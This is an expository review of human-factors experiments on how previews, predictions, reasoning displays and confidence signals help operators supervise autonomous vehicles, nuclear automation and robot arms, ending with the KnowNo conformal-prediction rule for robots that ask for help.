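A plan can also become wrong after the operator approves it. Suppose an agent proposes a route for an uncrewed boat because the channel is clear. The operator approves it at 10:00, and at 10:20 a fishing fleet enters the channel. To catch the problem, she has to recheck the old plan without being prompted, perhaps while she is judging new plans for three other vehicles.

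Predictions might be especially useful here. If the display shows that the boat should reach the harbour at 10:30, and it is still far away at 10:29, the operator can tell that something has gone wrong. To learn this from the reasoning behind the route, she would have to go back and check it against the current situation.

Two experiments with a simulated ground robot tested monitoring more directly. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues asked 45 students to play a soldier who tells a squad what its robot is doing. The robot appeared as an icon moving along a fixed path. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw the areas that would help or hinder it, and a third saw all of this plus its predicted status and uncertainty.

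The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered questions about the robot. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw the areas but not the predictions. Boyce and colleagues write that such displays could improve situation awareness, but the participants' answers did not confirm this. With 45 people divided among three displays, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, so it is weak evidence that predictions don't help.

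A 2016 follow-up led by Anthony Selkowitz compared four displays. According to Bhaskara, the robot reacted to obstacles on its route while red blocks showed how much of its resources each action would probably use. The simulation paused at these moments, and participants answered questions about the robot. Participants who saw the predicted outcomes understood the robot's reasoning better than those who saw the reasoning without predictions. They also did better on questions about what would happen next. Workload did not differ between the displays.

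Adding uncertainty to the predictions brought no further gain. Bhaskara takes this as a sign that operators can have too much information, but the study reported no significant difference between the displays with and without uncertainty, so it doesn't show that uncertainty did any harm.

The questions also gave an advantage to operators whose display included predictions, because they could see the predicted outcome on the screen when a researcher asked what would happen. The result shows that people read and understood the predictions, which they must do to notice when events depart from the plan. But both experiments measured awareness by asking questions, and a question directs the operator's attention to the robot at just the right moment. To find out whether predictions help people catch errors in a running plan, researchers would need a robot that sometimes goes wrong without warning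 and an operator who must decide without prompting when to stop it.

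## Ship navigators and the time it takes to read a fuller display

The navigator of a ship that steers itself supervises a plan already under way, but usually has minutes to question it. In the main experiment with navigators, a fuller display helped them understand the system but also slowed them down.

Ships avoid each other by following international regulations. When two ships are on crossing courses, for example, the ship that has the other on its right must give way, normally by slowing down or turning right to pass behind. A navigator who knows these rules can often predict what an automated system should do and compare that with the system's plan.

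The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes how Koen van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they use, then developed a display in workshops with five. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) then had 34 navigators interpret what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings showed them in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

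Fuller displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their mental workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and was about to do.

The navigators may have spent the extra time reading the reasons or searching for the plan among the additional marks. Reading was probably worth the time, since they ended up understanding more, but a better layout could save any time they spent searching.

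Complex traffic lowered navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension, whichever display they had. The one exception was that navigators with a fuller display still understood the system's reasoning well, although they needed longer to do so. Navigators are likely to have the least time in crowded water, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about extending such displays to urgent situations.

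### What counts as overload

Added information overloads a supervisor if she handles fewer errors correctly in the time available than she would have without it. This definition is more useful than judging overload by how full the screen looks, as people do when they complain of it, because a full screen does no harm by itself. So the same display can overload a driver and suit a navigator.

Four different costs can lead to overload, and each needs its own measurement.

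| Cost | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher workload | Using the display takes more mental effort | Questionnaires, pupil size, performance on a second task |
| Longer reading time | The supervisor understands the plan, but later | Seconds until she gives a correct answer or acts |
| Missed events elsewhere | Something happens while she is looking at the display | Share of events she detects away from the display |
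| Clutter | The relevant item is on the screen, but she can't pick it out | Time to find one item as others are added |

Of the burdens a fuller display can place on navigators, researchers measure workload most often, but it can stay the same while others, such as reading time, increase. A navigator who reads twice as much at the same comfortable pace works for longer but no harder, and may well give the same workload rating afterwards.

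The standard questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, can also hide a change. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. If a fuller display raised time pressure by 30 points and changed nothing else, a simple average of the six ratings would rise by only 5 points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

Researchers differ in what they count as a rise in workload. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found only two studies in which fuller displays increased it. In one, the rise came mainly from the scale for physical demand, perhaps because people counted reading more text as physical work. In the other, the evidence was that people's eyes rested on the display for longer, which is close to a measure of reading time.

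### Minutes at sea and seconds on the road

Whether a slow display matters depends on how much time the supervisor and the vehicle have left after everything else they must do. The figures below are invented. In the first column, two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each and are six nautical miles apart when the error becomes visible. In the second, a small boat turns across a ship's bow half a nautical mile ahead, and the gap closes at 20 knots.

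| | Ship in open water | Ship with a boat ahead | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when the error becomes visible | 12 min | 90 s | 4 s |
| Time the vehicle needs to get clear | 4 min | 60 s | 1.5 s |
| Time to notice, decide and act | 1 min | 15 s | 1.5 s |
| Time left for reading | 7 min | 15 s | 1 s |

Suppose the navigator needs 10 seconds to understand a plain display of the plan and 25 seconds to understand one that includes the reasons. In open water, the fuller display takes up only about 6% of the time left for reading. With the boat ahead, the navigator has only 15 seconds, which is enough for the plain display but 10 seconds too short for the fuller one.

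Even without reasons, a car's display needs to be much simpler than a ship's. If the plain version takes 0.8 seconds to read, the driver just finishes in time. If adding reasons makes it take two and a half times as long, as it does on the ship, the driver needs 2 seconds and finishes a second late. All these people might give the same workload rating if a researcher let them read without a deadline.

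If a fuller display added 15 seconds of reading to each check, a shore-based operator who checked 60 decisions an hour for several ships would spend another 15 minutes of each hour reading.

In *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency collision avoidance*, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) consider ships whose automated system abruptly hands control to the officer on board. They point out that many emergencies require quick decisions, and that officers who have grown used to automation may have less skill and experience.

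In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision as they chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice from an imperfect agent. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Showing more of the agent's reasoning improved their accuracy, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. In a similar experiment with a 25-second limit, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit probably hurried many people.

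Urgency may also change how people respond to the same information. Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024) found that in highly critical situations, showing an agent's projections of its surroundings made people less likely to comply with the agent. Lower compliance helps only when the agent is wrong, so this result doesn't show whether the projections helped.

### What the reviews found

For *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experimental studies that compared fuller and plainer displays in safety-critical work. Workload rose in two studies, fell in four, and did not change in the others that reported results for it. Nine studies measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect.

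The results depended on what people had to do.

| Job | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an agent's proposals | 6 | Too little evidence | No change | Three studies found more accurate decisions |
| Supervise an agent and intervene | 5 | Unchanged or better | Mostly lower, one rise | Mostly better |
| Only monitor an agent | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Mixed | Hardly measured |

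The review has the least evidence about monitoring, the job most like waiting for a silent failure. Most participants in the monitoring studies only watched, so the researchers could not count how many errors they caught. Twelve of the 17 studies also used students or other people without experience of the job, which makes the later ship experiment valuable despite its small sample of 34 navigators.

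The review reported no loss of accuracy with fuller displays, although some experiments with uncrewed vehicles have found one.

Earlier reviews covered fewer studies and reached more cautious conclusions. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) reviewed five experiments. According to the later review, they found emerging evidence that people use automation more accurately when they can see more of its workings, and possible evidence that their awareness improves. They also found a possible increase in workload, which one study measured by pupil size. But adding information did not consistently improve performance. Another review of five experiments, two of which Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft had also covered, found the evidence for the main theories of transparency incomplete or inconclusive.

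Two attempts to pool findings statistically also produced different results. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that an analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed from transparency. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten varied studies may be too few to detect a benefit, so this result does not show that there is none.

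Averages of this kind are hard to interpret anyway. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) examined experiments based on the US Army Research Laboratory's three-level model and found that designers had put different information at the same level, and sometimes the same information at different levels. Two experiments on "level 2 transparency" may therefore have tested quite different displays.

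### Why some fuller displays are faster

The delay in the ship experiment is unusual. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in most studies, more transparency either shortened decision times or did not affect them. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions. Correct decisions took 11.7 seconds with the plainer display and 10.7 with the fuller one, and workload ratings fell from 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10.

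The two tasks differ enough to explain much of this. The students had to work out which vehicle was better after allowing for things like rain, and the fuller display showed them the agent's calculations, which replaced some of their own. The navigators had to understand what the system had decided and planned, and its reasons were extra reading. To predict reading time, a designer could ask whether the new information saves the supervisor a step or adds one.

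Another possible explanation is that the fuller display made the students more inclined to agree with the agent, and agreeing is quick. They accepted about 91% of its good advice with the fuller display, up from about 86%, but rejected bad advice no more often (73% compared with 72%).

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports the same pattern in a pooled analysis of six such experiments. Fuller displays led to faster decisions, lower workload and more correct acceptances, but not to more correct rejections, which matter most for a supervisor whose job is to catch errors.

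*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* provides more direct evidence that people check less. Participants could verify an agent's advice with a calculator, at a small financial penalty. Those who saw more of the agent's reasoning used the calculator less and, unlike people with the plainer display, did not take longer over high-risk decisions. Their accuracy and workload were no different. If time had been the only measure, the fuller display would have looked like an improvement.

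### Extra screens in a nuclear control room

Most of these experiments gave people one simplified task. But in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed operating crews in a simulator of a full nuclear power plant.

In the first two of the three experiments, the crews ran the plant with help from many small automatic functions, such as controllers and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions). The more transparent displays showed what these functions were doing, partly through marks beside the relevant components. Operators with these displays reported lower workload, responded faster when something went wrong, detected more abnormal readings, and completed more of their tasks.

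In the third experiment, a single automated agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. The crews had to monitor it and intervene if necessary. Some crews had dedicated screens that showed which step the agent was on, any alerts, and its past and current activities. Other crews had to infer what it was doing from the plant's readings.

With the dedicated screens, operators had no better situation awareness and met their goals no more often. They detected fewer abnormal readings and checked information about the plant less often. Their workload ratings did not change.

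The operators seem to have missed events elsewhere, the third drawback in the table. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* suggests that they could not monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention. For example, an operator reading about step 14 of a procedure would not be looking at the pressure gauge. Measuring workload alone would not have revealed this problem.

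The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where its information appeared, so we can't tell whether the dedicated screens failed because they were separate or because a plan for a whole plant is harder to follow than the state of one valve. If separation was the problem, a ship's planned path should appear on the chart the navigator already watches, but moving it there wouldn't help much if the problem was the plan's complexity.

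### Asking for detail, or hearing it

One remedy is to keep the display plain and let the supervisor ask for more. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this in two experiments. In the first, 73 students chose before each of 50 missions whether to see the agent's calculations, and they asked for them 39% of the time. In the second, 88 students could open the calculations with a click, and did on 43% of missions. Across both experiments, 33 students never asked for the calculations and 16 always did.

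Decisions were no more accurate when people could choose whether to see the calculations than when the calculations were always or never shown. In the first experiment, having the choice also increased workload, perhaps because choosing took effort.

Students in the first experiment asked for detail on the missions they rated as harder (an average of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others). That is sensible, but a mission's difficulty doesn't show whether the agent's recommendation is wrong. The agent's mistakes were visible in its calculations, such as a missing allowance for rain. Students who didn't open the calculations on a mission that seemed easy had to find the mistake without them. Providing detail only on request has this weakness whenever a system fails without warning, because the supervisor must suspect a problem before asking.

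The researchers had also deliberately made the full display uncluttered and quick to load, so hiding it could save the students little time. An earlier study they cite found a clearer benefit. People who requested information when they needed it decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate.

A display can also stay empty until the plan changes. This saves reading, but in Toyota's simulator more drivers hit the undetected object with an arrow that appeared only when the plan changed than with markers that were always on. A ship's display could show the planned path continuously and add the reasons only when the path changes. The navigator could then still see that the ship was holding its course when it ought to turn, but the display wouldn't prompt her to look.

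Spoken messages are another option. In the second nuclear experiment, crews who heard what equipment had failed and why reported better situation awareness than crews who heard only what had failed, or nothing. In the first, feedback limited to what had failed made no difference to awareness. But speech also takes time, about four seconds for ten words at an ordinary speaking rate, which is acceptable in a control room but too long for most emergencies on the road. A signal like Kunze's light strip and vibrating seat is quicker, but conveys only how uncertain the car is, not why.

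Hiding the automation instead would leave the operator with nothing extra to read, but it can be dangerous, as Skraaning and colleagues illustrate with the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliner. Its developers had intentionally hidden an automatic flight-control function from the pilots. When such a function goes wrong, the crew has to diagnose something it may not know exists.

Explaining the system before the work begins avoids the time it takes to read a fuller display, without hiding anything. Pharmer and colleagues tested this with students in a simplified ship simulation. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, a decision aid recommended turning left or right, and the student had eight seconds to choose. The aid was right on 28 of the 32 encounters that needed a turn. In an earlier experiment, students had followed such advice only 71% of the time, and were especially reluctant to turn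 left, which goes against the usual rule.

For the new experiment, the researchers added the rules of the road to the aid and told students beforehand which factors it used. The students followed its advice more often and steered more safely. Some of that gain may have come from the advice itself, which now agreed better with rules they already knew. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation brought no benefit.

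The explanation helped because it made students more willing to follow an aid that was usually right. In the four encounters where the aid was wrong, following it would have steered the ship the wrong way.

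## Previewing a robot's movement before it happens

A robot arm fixed to a table can stand still while its supervisor inspects the next movement, which a car or ship under way can't do. But an arm's movement is harder to picture than a vehicle's course, because the whole arm sweeps through the space above the table and the elbow can hit something that the hand misses.

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues at Brown University built a preview for this problem. They tested it with 32 people in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017) and described the system more fully in a journal version, *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (2019).

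### From joint angles to a picture

The planning software produces a list of moments, with an angle for every joint at each moment. These numbers mean little to a supervisor, so the display has to work out where each part of the arm will be. As an invented example, take an arm with only two joints, whose upper arm and forearm are both 40 cm long. If the upper arm points up at angle *a* from the horizontal and the elbow bends by a further angle *b*, the hand's position relative to the shoulder, in centimetres, is:

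forward = 40 cos *a* + 40 cos(*a* + *b*)

up = 40 sin *a* + 40 sin(*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0° and *b* = 90°, the hand is 40 cm forward and 40 cm up. With *a* = 90° and *b* = −90°, the hand is in the same place, but the elbow is directly above the shoulder instead of 40 cm in front of it. A block in front of the shoulder would obstruct only the first posture. A preview of the hand alone could not show this difference, so Rosen and colleagues drew the whole arm.

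They used a Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the real world. It showed several blue copies of the arm at successive points along the planned trajectory, shaded from light to dark to show the direction of movement. The team had first tried an animation, but people had to watch it several times.

The wearer lined up the graphics with the real robot by using hand gestures to drag a life-size virtual robot onto it. The headset then kept the graphics in place as the wearer walked around, but over long use they drifted by several centimetres, enough to make a near miss look like a collision or vice versa.

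### Fourteen movements over a table

Each participant judged 14 arm movements over a table of blocks. Half the movements hit a block, though participants didn't know the proportion. The blocks partly hid one another, so nobody could see them all from one place.

Everyone judged the same 14 movements in three ways. With the headset, they saw the blue arms among the real blocks. On a flat screen, they saw the same blue arms in a 3D scene recorded by a depth camera and changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. Without a preview, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

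| | Headset | Flat screen | No preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements judged correctly | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Average time to judge a movement | 12.0 s | 19.4 s | Not comparable |
| Workload, out of 100 | 35 | 42 | 37 |
| Felt able to predict collisions, out of 7 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell colliding movements from safe ones, regardless of how readily they say "collision". The formula is *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*), where *H* is the share of colliding movements they call collisions, *F* is the share of safe movements they call collisions, and z converts each share to standard deviations. Someone who calls 80% of colliding movements and 20% of safe ones collisions scores about 1.7, while someone who calls 80% of both kinds collisions scores zero.

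The headset gave higher accuracy, faster times and lower workload than the screen, and the differences were statistically significant. The 2017 paper reports a time saving of 62% and the journal version reports 38%, although both give it as 7.4 seconds. The correct figure is 38%, because the average time was 19.4 seconds with the screen and 12.0 seconds with the headset, which is 62% of the screen time.

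The comparison with no preview is less reliable. All participants did the trials without a preview first, so they had already seen the 14 movements when they used the displays. Without a preview, they also had to decide while the arm was moving, whereas a preview stayed up until they answered. Even with these advantages, participants were not significantly more accurate with the flat screen than when watching the arm.

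The screen has another weakness, which this experiment didn't test. Its picture of the blocks came from a camera, so the supervisor wouldn't see an object the camera missed. A supervisor wearing a headset sees the real table and can notice when a planned trajectory runs through an object the robot hasn't detected, much as a driver can with a path drawn on the road.

### Rejecting a plan

In the Brown system, the supervisor places a virtual gripper where she wants the robot's hand to go, says "plan", and inspects the proposed movement. The robot moves only when she says "move". If she spots a collision, she can ask for another plan or change the goal. The planner is partly random, so a second path to the same goal will almost certainly differ from the first.

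Neither choice gives the planner any information about what was wrong. If a block is missing from the software's model of the scene, its next path may hit the same block. Suppose half of all plans collide and the supervisor judges 76% of each kind correctly. Then 24% of the plans she approves will still collide, no matter how many she rejected first. Rosen and colleagues did not test this part of the system. Their participants judged prerecorded movements and could not change them.

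### Working around a drone

A preview can also help someone who shares a room with a robot and only needs to keep out of its way. Michael Walker and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in 2018 with 60 people and a drone. Participants had eight minutes to string beads in a set colour order, moving between six workstations, according to the university's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018). The drone used the same workstations and had priority, so people had to stop and move elsewhere when it approached.

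All participants wore a headset. One group of 12 saw no graphics but knew that the drone always faced the way it was flying. The other four groups each saw a different display. Szafir (2019), one of the researchers, reports the results in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*.

| Display | What it showed | Time lost to interruptions, compared with no graphics | Usefulness, out of 7 |
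|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | The planned path, with arrival and departure times | Less | 6.96 |
| Arrow | The drone's immediate next movement | Less | 6.67 |
| Gaze | Virtual features that made the drone appear to look where it was going | Less | 5.83 |
| Map | The drone's current position, with a pointer when it was out of view | No clear difference | 4.21 |

People lost less time when the display helped them predict where the drone would go than when it only showed where the drone was. Waypoints were also the only display that people rated as significantly clearer than no graphics, perhaps because the timers showed how long a workstation would stay free. The results don't show that a full path is better than a simple arrow, since people gave the two similar usefulness ratings.

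The task rewarded people for planning around the drone but not for catching its mistakes. A person who trusted the waypoints completely would do very well at it but would be poorly prepared if the drone left its path.

### A robot that reaches for the wrong place

In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) deliberately made their robot fail. Sixteen people at Monash University in Australia each handed an 8 cm cube to a robot arm. In half of the conditions, the researchers shifted the robot's estimate of the cube's position by about 10 cm in a random direction and rotated it by about 10 degrees around each axis. The arm then reached for the wrong place, and the participant had to move the cube into the gripper.

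The headset drew a wireframe cube where the robot estimated the cube was, and a translucent gripper where it planned to close its fingers. The shift in the robot's estimate was wider than the cube, so the graphics made the mistake hard to miss. For comparison, the same people did the task wearing the headset with the graphics off.

When the error wasn't added, four handovers failed with the graphics and four without them. When it was added, four failed with the graphics and ten without them, with 48 successes in each condition. The difference favors the graphics, but if the handovers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten.

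The researchers noticed that people who could see the planned grasp moved their hand there quickly and held still, while the others kept adjusting as the arm approached. With the graphics, people rated the task as less demanding and felt safer, and their trust rose from 3.06 to 3.94 out of 5.

Newbury and colleagues conclude that the graphics improved perceived safety and fluency more when the robot was wrong. One of their statistical tests supports this, but they found no such interaction in their main analysis.

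The experiment shows that a preview can help even when nobody corrects the robot, because participants adapted to the error by moving the cube. They could do this because they were holding the cube, but a supervisor can't move a fixed obstacle, such as a wall, out of a robot's planned path. Participants also knew when each handover would begin, since they started it with a voice command, and in the error conditions the robot was wrong every time.

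### Four people and a 97% success rate

In *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Gad (2024) found that people who watched a preview of a robot's task identified 97% of the failures. The study had only four participants, who each saw seven failures, so together they missed about one out of 28.

The headset showed a virtual arm that was supposed to stack a red cube on a blue one. Text blocks listed the steps of its multi-step plan, such as "Put blue cube in container". The cubes on the table were real, so the virtual arm could not move them, and coloured slabs marked where they would have ended up. Gad staged the failures by building these faults into the preview:

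- The arm stacked the cubes in the wrong order, or put the blue cube where the red one had been.
- The gripper opened too early, or never closed.
- The software received a wrong position for picking up or putting down a cube.
- The plan left out the step of grasping the blue cube.

Participants watched ten cases, three of them successful, and marked each as a success or a failure. They could replay any step. The reversed stack was the hardest to judge because it looked like a finished job, and people had to compare the replay with the text to find the mistake. Showing both the steps and the movement therefore helped, since either could reveal an error in the other.

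Participants said they would probably have missed the failures without the plan or the replay, but the study had no comparison group that watched without these aids. They also recognised the successful cases, so they were not marking everything as a failure.

Some of these faults would also be hard to preview on a working robot. If a real gripper slips because its pads are worn, a simulation with unworn pads will still show a successful grasp. A preview can expose errors in the plan, but it can expose errors in execution only if the simulation includes the faults that cause them.

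### A path on a phone or on the floor

In a 2026 study described in NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, researchers at Bowling Green State University and New York University displayed a mobile robot's plans on an ordinary Android phone, because headsets are expensive and awkward to wear all day. The phone's camera view showed a pin at the robot's destination, a line of dots along its route, or a virtual copy of the robot surrounded by a safety zone.

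In a series of scenarios, the 58 participants had to identify the robot's goal, recognise obstacles, say whether an object would interfere with the robot, and predict which areas would stay safe for people. Their average score was 86.5%, and more than 96% said that the display improved their understanding and their confidence in predicting what the robot would do.

The questions tested understanding as well as confidence. But NYU Tandon doesn't mention a group that answered without the display, so there is no baseline for the 86.5%, and the claim that people became "significantly better" at anticipating the robot is based on participants' own impressions. NYU Tandon also doesn't mention any staged errors by the robot. The closest test of error detection was the question about objects in the way, and people knew from the question what to look for.

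In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) criticise this study and others for using static scenes or few notable events, and for measuring awareness of the robot but not of the surroundings. Their experiment at Duke University put 30 people in a cluttered room with a robot dog that searched for places where the participants had to solve word puzzles. Red arrows showed the robot's path for the next 4.5 metres. Half the participants saw the arrows on the floor through a headset, and the others saw them on a phone map that gave the same information.

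The researchers paused the experiment three times, each time blanking the view and asking participants about the robot and the surroundings. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 people with the floor display knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with the phone. But the floor display did not help people predict what the robot would do next, which is the main purpose of showing a path. It also did not help them notice hazards, such as a remote-controlled car that crossed their way.

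Gaze recordings suggest why. Phone users spent 65% of their viewing time looking at the phone. People with the floor display spent 35% on a small map in the corner of their view and 28% on the graphics in the room. Both groups spent about 30% on the room itself, but people with the floor display felt that it distracted them less.

Showing the path in the real scene gave a clear advantage in the Brown experiment but very little in the Duke experiment, possibly because the robots moved differently. Brown's robot arm reached between blocks, and a flat picture hides the depth people need to judge whether the arm will hit one. Duke's robot dog stayed on the floor, so a flat map left out little that mattered. However, the Duke experiment had only 15 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

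People often assume that a robot's field of view matches their own. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, published in 2025, reports an assembly experiment with 41 people in which marking the limits of the robot's view directly in the workspace gave the highest accuracy but took longer to interpret. Some of the fuller displays for ship navigators also take longer to read.

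### Speaking and projecting

Speech leaves a worker's eyes and hands free. The robot in *Human-Guided Co-Manipulation of Carbon Fiber Plies* (2026) helps a person handle sheets of carbon fibre and can announce its status, intentions and actions aloud. Speech works for announcing a step such as "I will rotate the table", but as Rosen and colleagues point out, a robot can't usefully recite the joint angles of a whole movement. A worker who hears that the arm is about to fetch a part still doesn't know whether its elbow will hit her head.

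Speech also takes time, so the robot may have to wait or move slowly. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes an assistive robot that feeds a person or scratches their arm, and changes its motion on request. It pauses while it works out each change, and its hand moves no faster than 10 cm per second. Even at that speed, the hand would travel 40 cm during a four-second sentence.

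Projecting the plan onto the floor or table lets everyone nearby see it without a headset. Gad describes a driverless forklift at Örebro University in Sweden that projects its intended movement onto the floor ahead. But projection needs controlled lighting, and objects can block the beam. A mark on a table also can't easily show how an arm will move above it.

When a robot can predict a failure, warning people beforehand helps. *TanCRAFT* (2026) reports that Mannem and colleagues found people preferred explanations given before a robot's failure to those given afterwards. This preference is weaker evidence of a benefit than a reduction in accidents would be.

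### When faults are rare

Errors were frequent in the experiments at Brown, Monash and Chalmers, so participants had good reason to expect them. In *Happily Error After* (2023), people used a virtual-reality headset or a screen to correct a robot's perception, and on every trial the robot failed to detect an object. Frequent errors let researchers collect many responses quickly, but such experiments test whether people can recognise an error when they are looking for one.

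Suppose instead that an arm makes 500 movements in a shift, and one of them would end in a collision. Checking every preview for 12 seconds would take 100 minutes. A supervisor who was right 76% of the time would also reject about 120 safe movements. After so many false alarms, she would probably start to glance at the previews instead of studying them, and she might miss the arm's elbow clipping a block.

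A working supervisor may also have other things to do, whereas a bystander who only has to predict the robot's next movement can give that their full attention. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants monitored a four-legged robot's exploration on a map, responded to alerts and guided the robot out of trouble, while checking whether it had labelled objects correctly.

Operators who foresee trouble can still correct the robot badly. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle, so an experiment that counted only early interventions would have ranked the novices first. But the novices often sent the robot to badly chosen points, which caused needless detours, whereas the experts steered it away from places where it was likely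 to fail.

*Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people supervising simulated robots that were still learning, over about 2,000 attempts at three tasks. The supervisors tended to take over when the robot was making little progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A stalled robot is fairly easy to notice, but an arm heading for a block it hasn't detected may move smoothly until the collision. A supervisor who waits for the robot to struggle would therefore get no use from the preview.

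## Robots that report doubt or ask for help

Someone who operates a robot from another room sees only what its cameras and sensors send back, so she has little information to judge by when its software starts to make mistakes. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, tested whether showing her how confident the robot is helps. Later researchers had the robot stop and ask for help.

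### A robot that misreads its signs

The robot drove along a hallway and around five boxes. Each box had a written label (left, right or U-turn) that the operator could read through the camera, and a barcode that she believed gave the robot the same direction. Her screen displayed the direction the robot had supposedly read. She could switch as often as she liked between letting the robot drive and steering it herself in an assisted mode, where she could easily overrule it.

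The robot actually followed a stored path, and the researchers had decided in advance where its reliability would drop. During each drop, which lasted about a third of the course, the robot appeared to misread barcodes and headed for the wrong side of the next box. Operators who let it pass on the wrong side lost 20 points out of 100, and their pay depended partly on their score. The labels became readable about 0.9 metres from the box, and the robot's top speed was about 0.12 metres per second, so operators had roughly seven seconds to compare the label with the robot's reading and take over. Every 25 seconds, the researchers asked them whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

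In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco summarises her team's comparison of 12 operators who had no confidence display with 16 who had one. Those with the display switched modes more often and at better times, letting the robot drive while it was reliable and steering themselves when it wasn't. They took fewer wrong turns, hit fewer objects and finished sooner. They also reported a higher workload, but their trust in the robot was no different from the other group's.

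(A project report that Grantome reproduces states that such feedback "can improve trust". It gives no figures, so Yanco's more specific summary is the better guide.)

Age may account for some of the extra switching. Operators with the display were 22 years old on average, while those without it were 37, and the team found that older operators were less willing to switch modes.

People did better with the display but trusted the robot no more. The researchers suspected this was because the display showed mainly bad news, since the best it could report was that the robot was working as intended, and because it never explained why the robot misread a label. Operators may also have credited themselves rather than the robot. Those with the display rated their own performance higher, and Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had already found, in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot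 systems*, that operators' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

An operator could have caught every misreading without the confidence display by comparing the robot's reading with the label. The display was useful because it showed her when to check. But the researchers staged the errors, so they presumably staged the confidence too. A real robot's confidence might not drop for every misreading.

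Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. That would save the operator some work, but a blank display would be ambiguous, as it was in Toyota's simulator when no arrow appeared.

### From a gauge to a question

An operator with a confidence gauge must decide when to check it and how low the reading must be before she acts. A robot that asks for help makes both decisions for her. It can also stop while it waits, which gives her time to think, and narrow the problem to a choice between two or three actions.

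The engineer has to decide how much doubt should make the robot ask for help. As with a car's confidence signal, this means trading off false alarms against silent failures. A raw confidence figure is a poor basis for the decision because it may be badly calibrated.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a way to set the level for robots whose plans come from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The model receives a text description of the objects in front of the robot and an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave". It writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then picks one by letter, and KnowNo uses the probability the model gives each letter as the rating for that action. It rates letters instead of whole sentences because longer sentences tend to get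 lower probabilities regardless of their content.

### Turning ratings into a rule

KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable ratings into a rule with a known error rate. It needs a set of calibration cases, situations for which a person has already marked the correct action. For each one, the software calculates a score that is high when the model gave the correct action a low rating:

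score = 1 − (the model's rating of the correct action)

The engineer chooses an error allowance, ε, such as 15%. With *N* calibration cases, the cut-off *q* is a particular score from the list:

*q* = the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉th smallest of the *N* scores

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In a new situation, the software keeps every action rated at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

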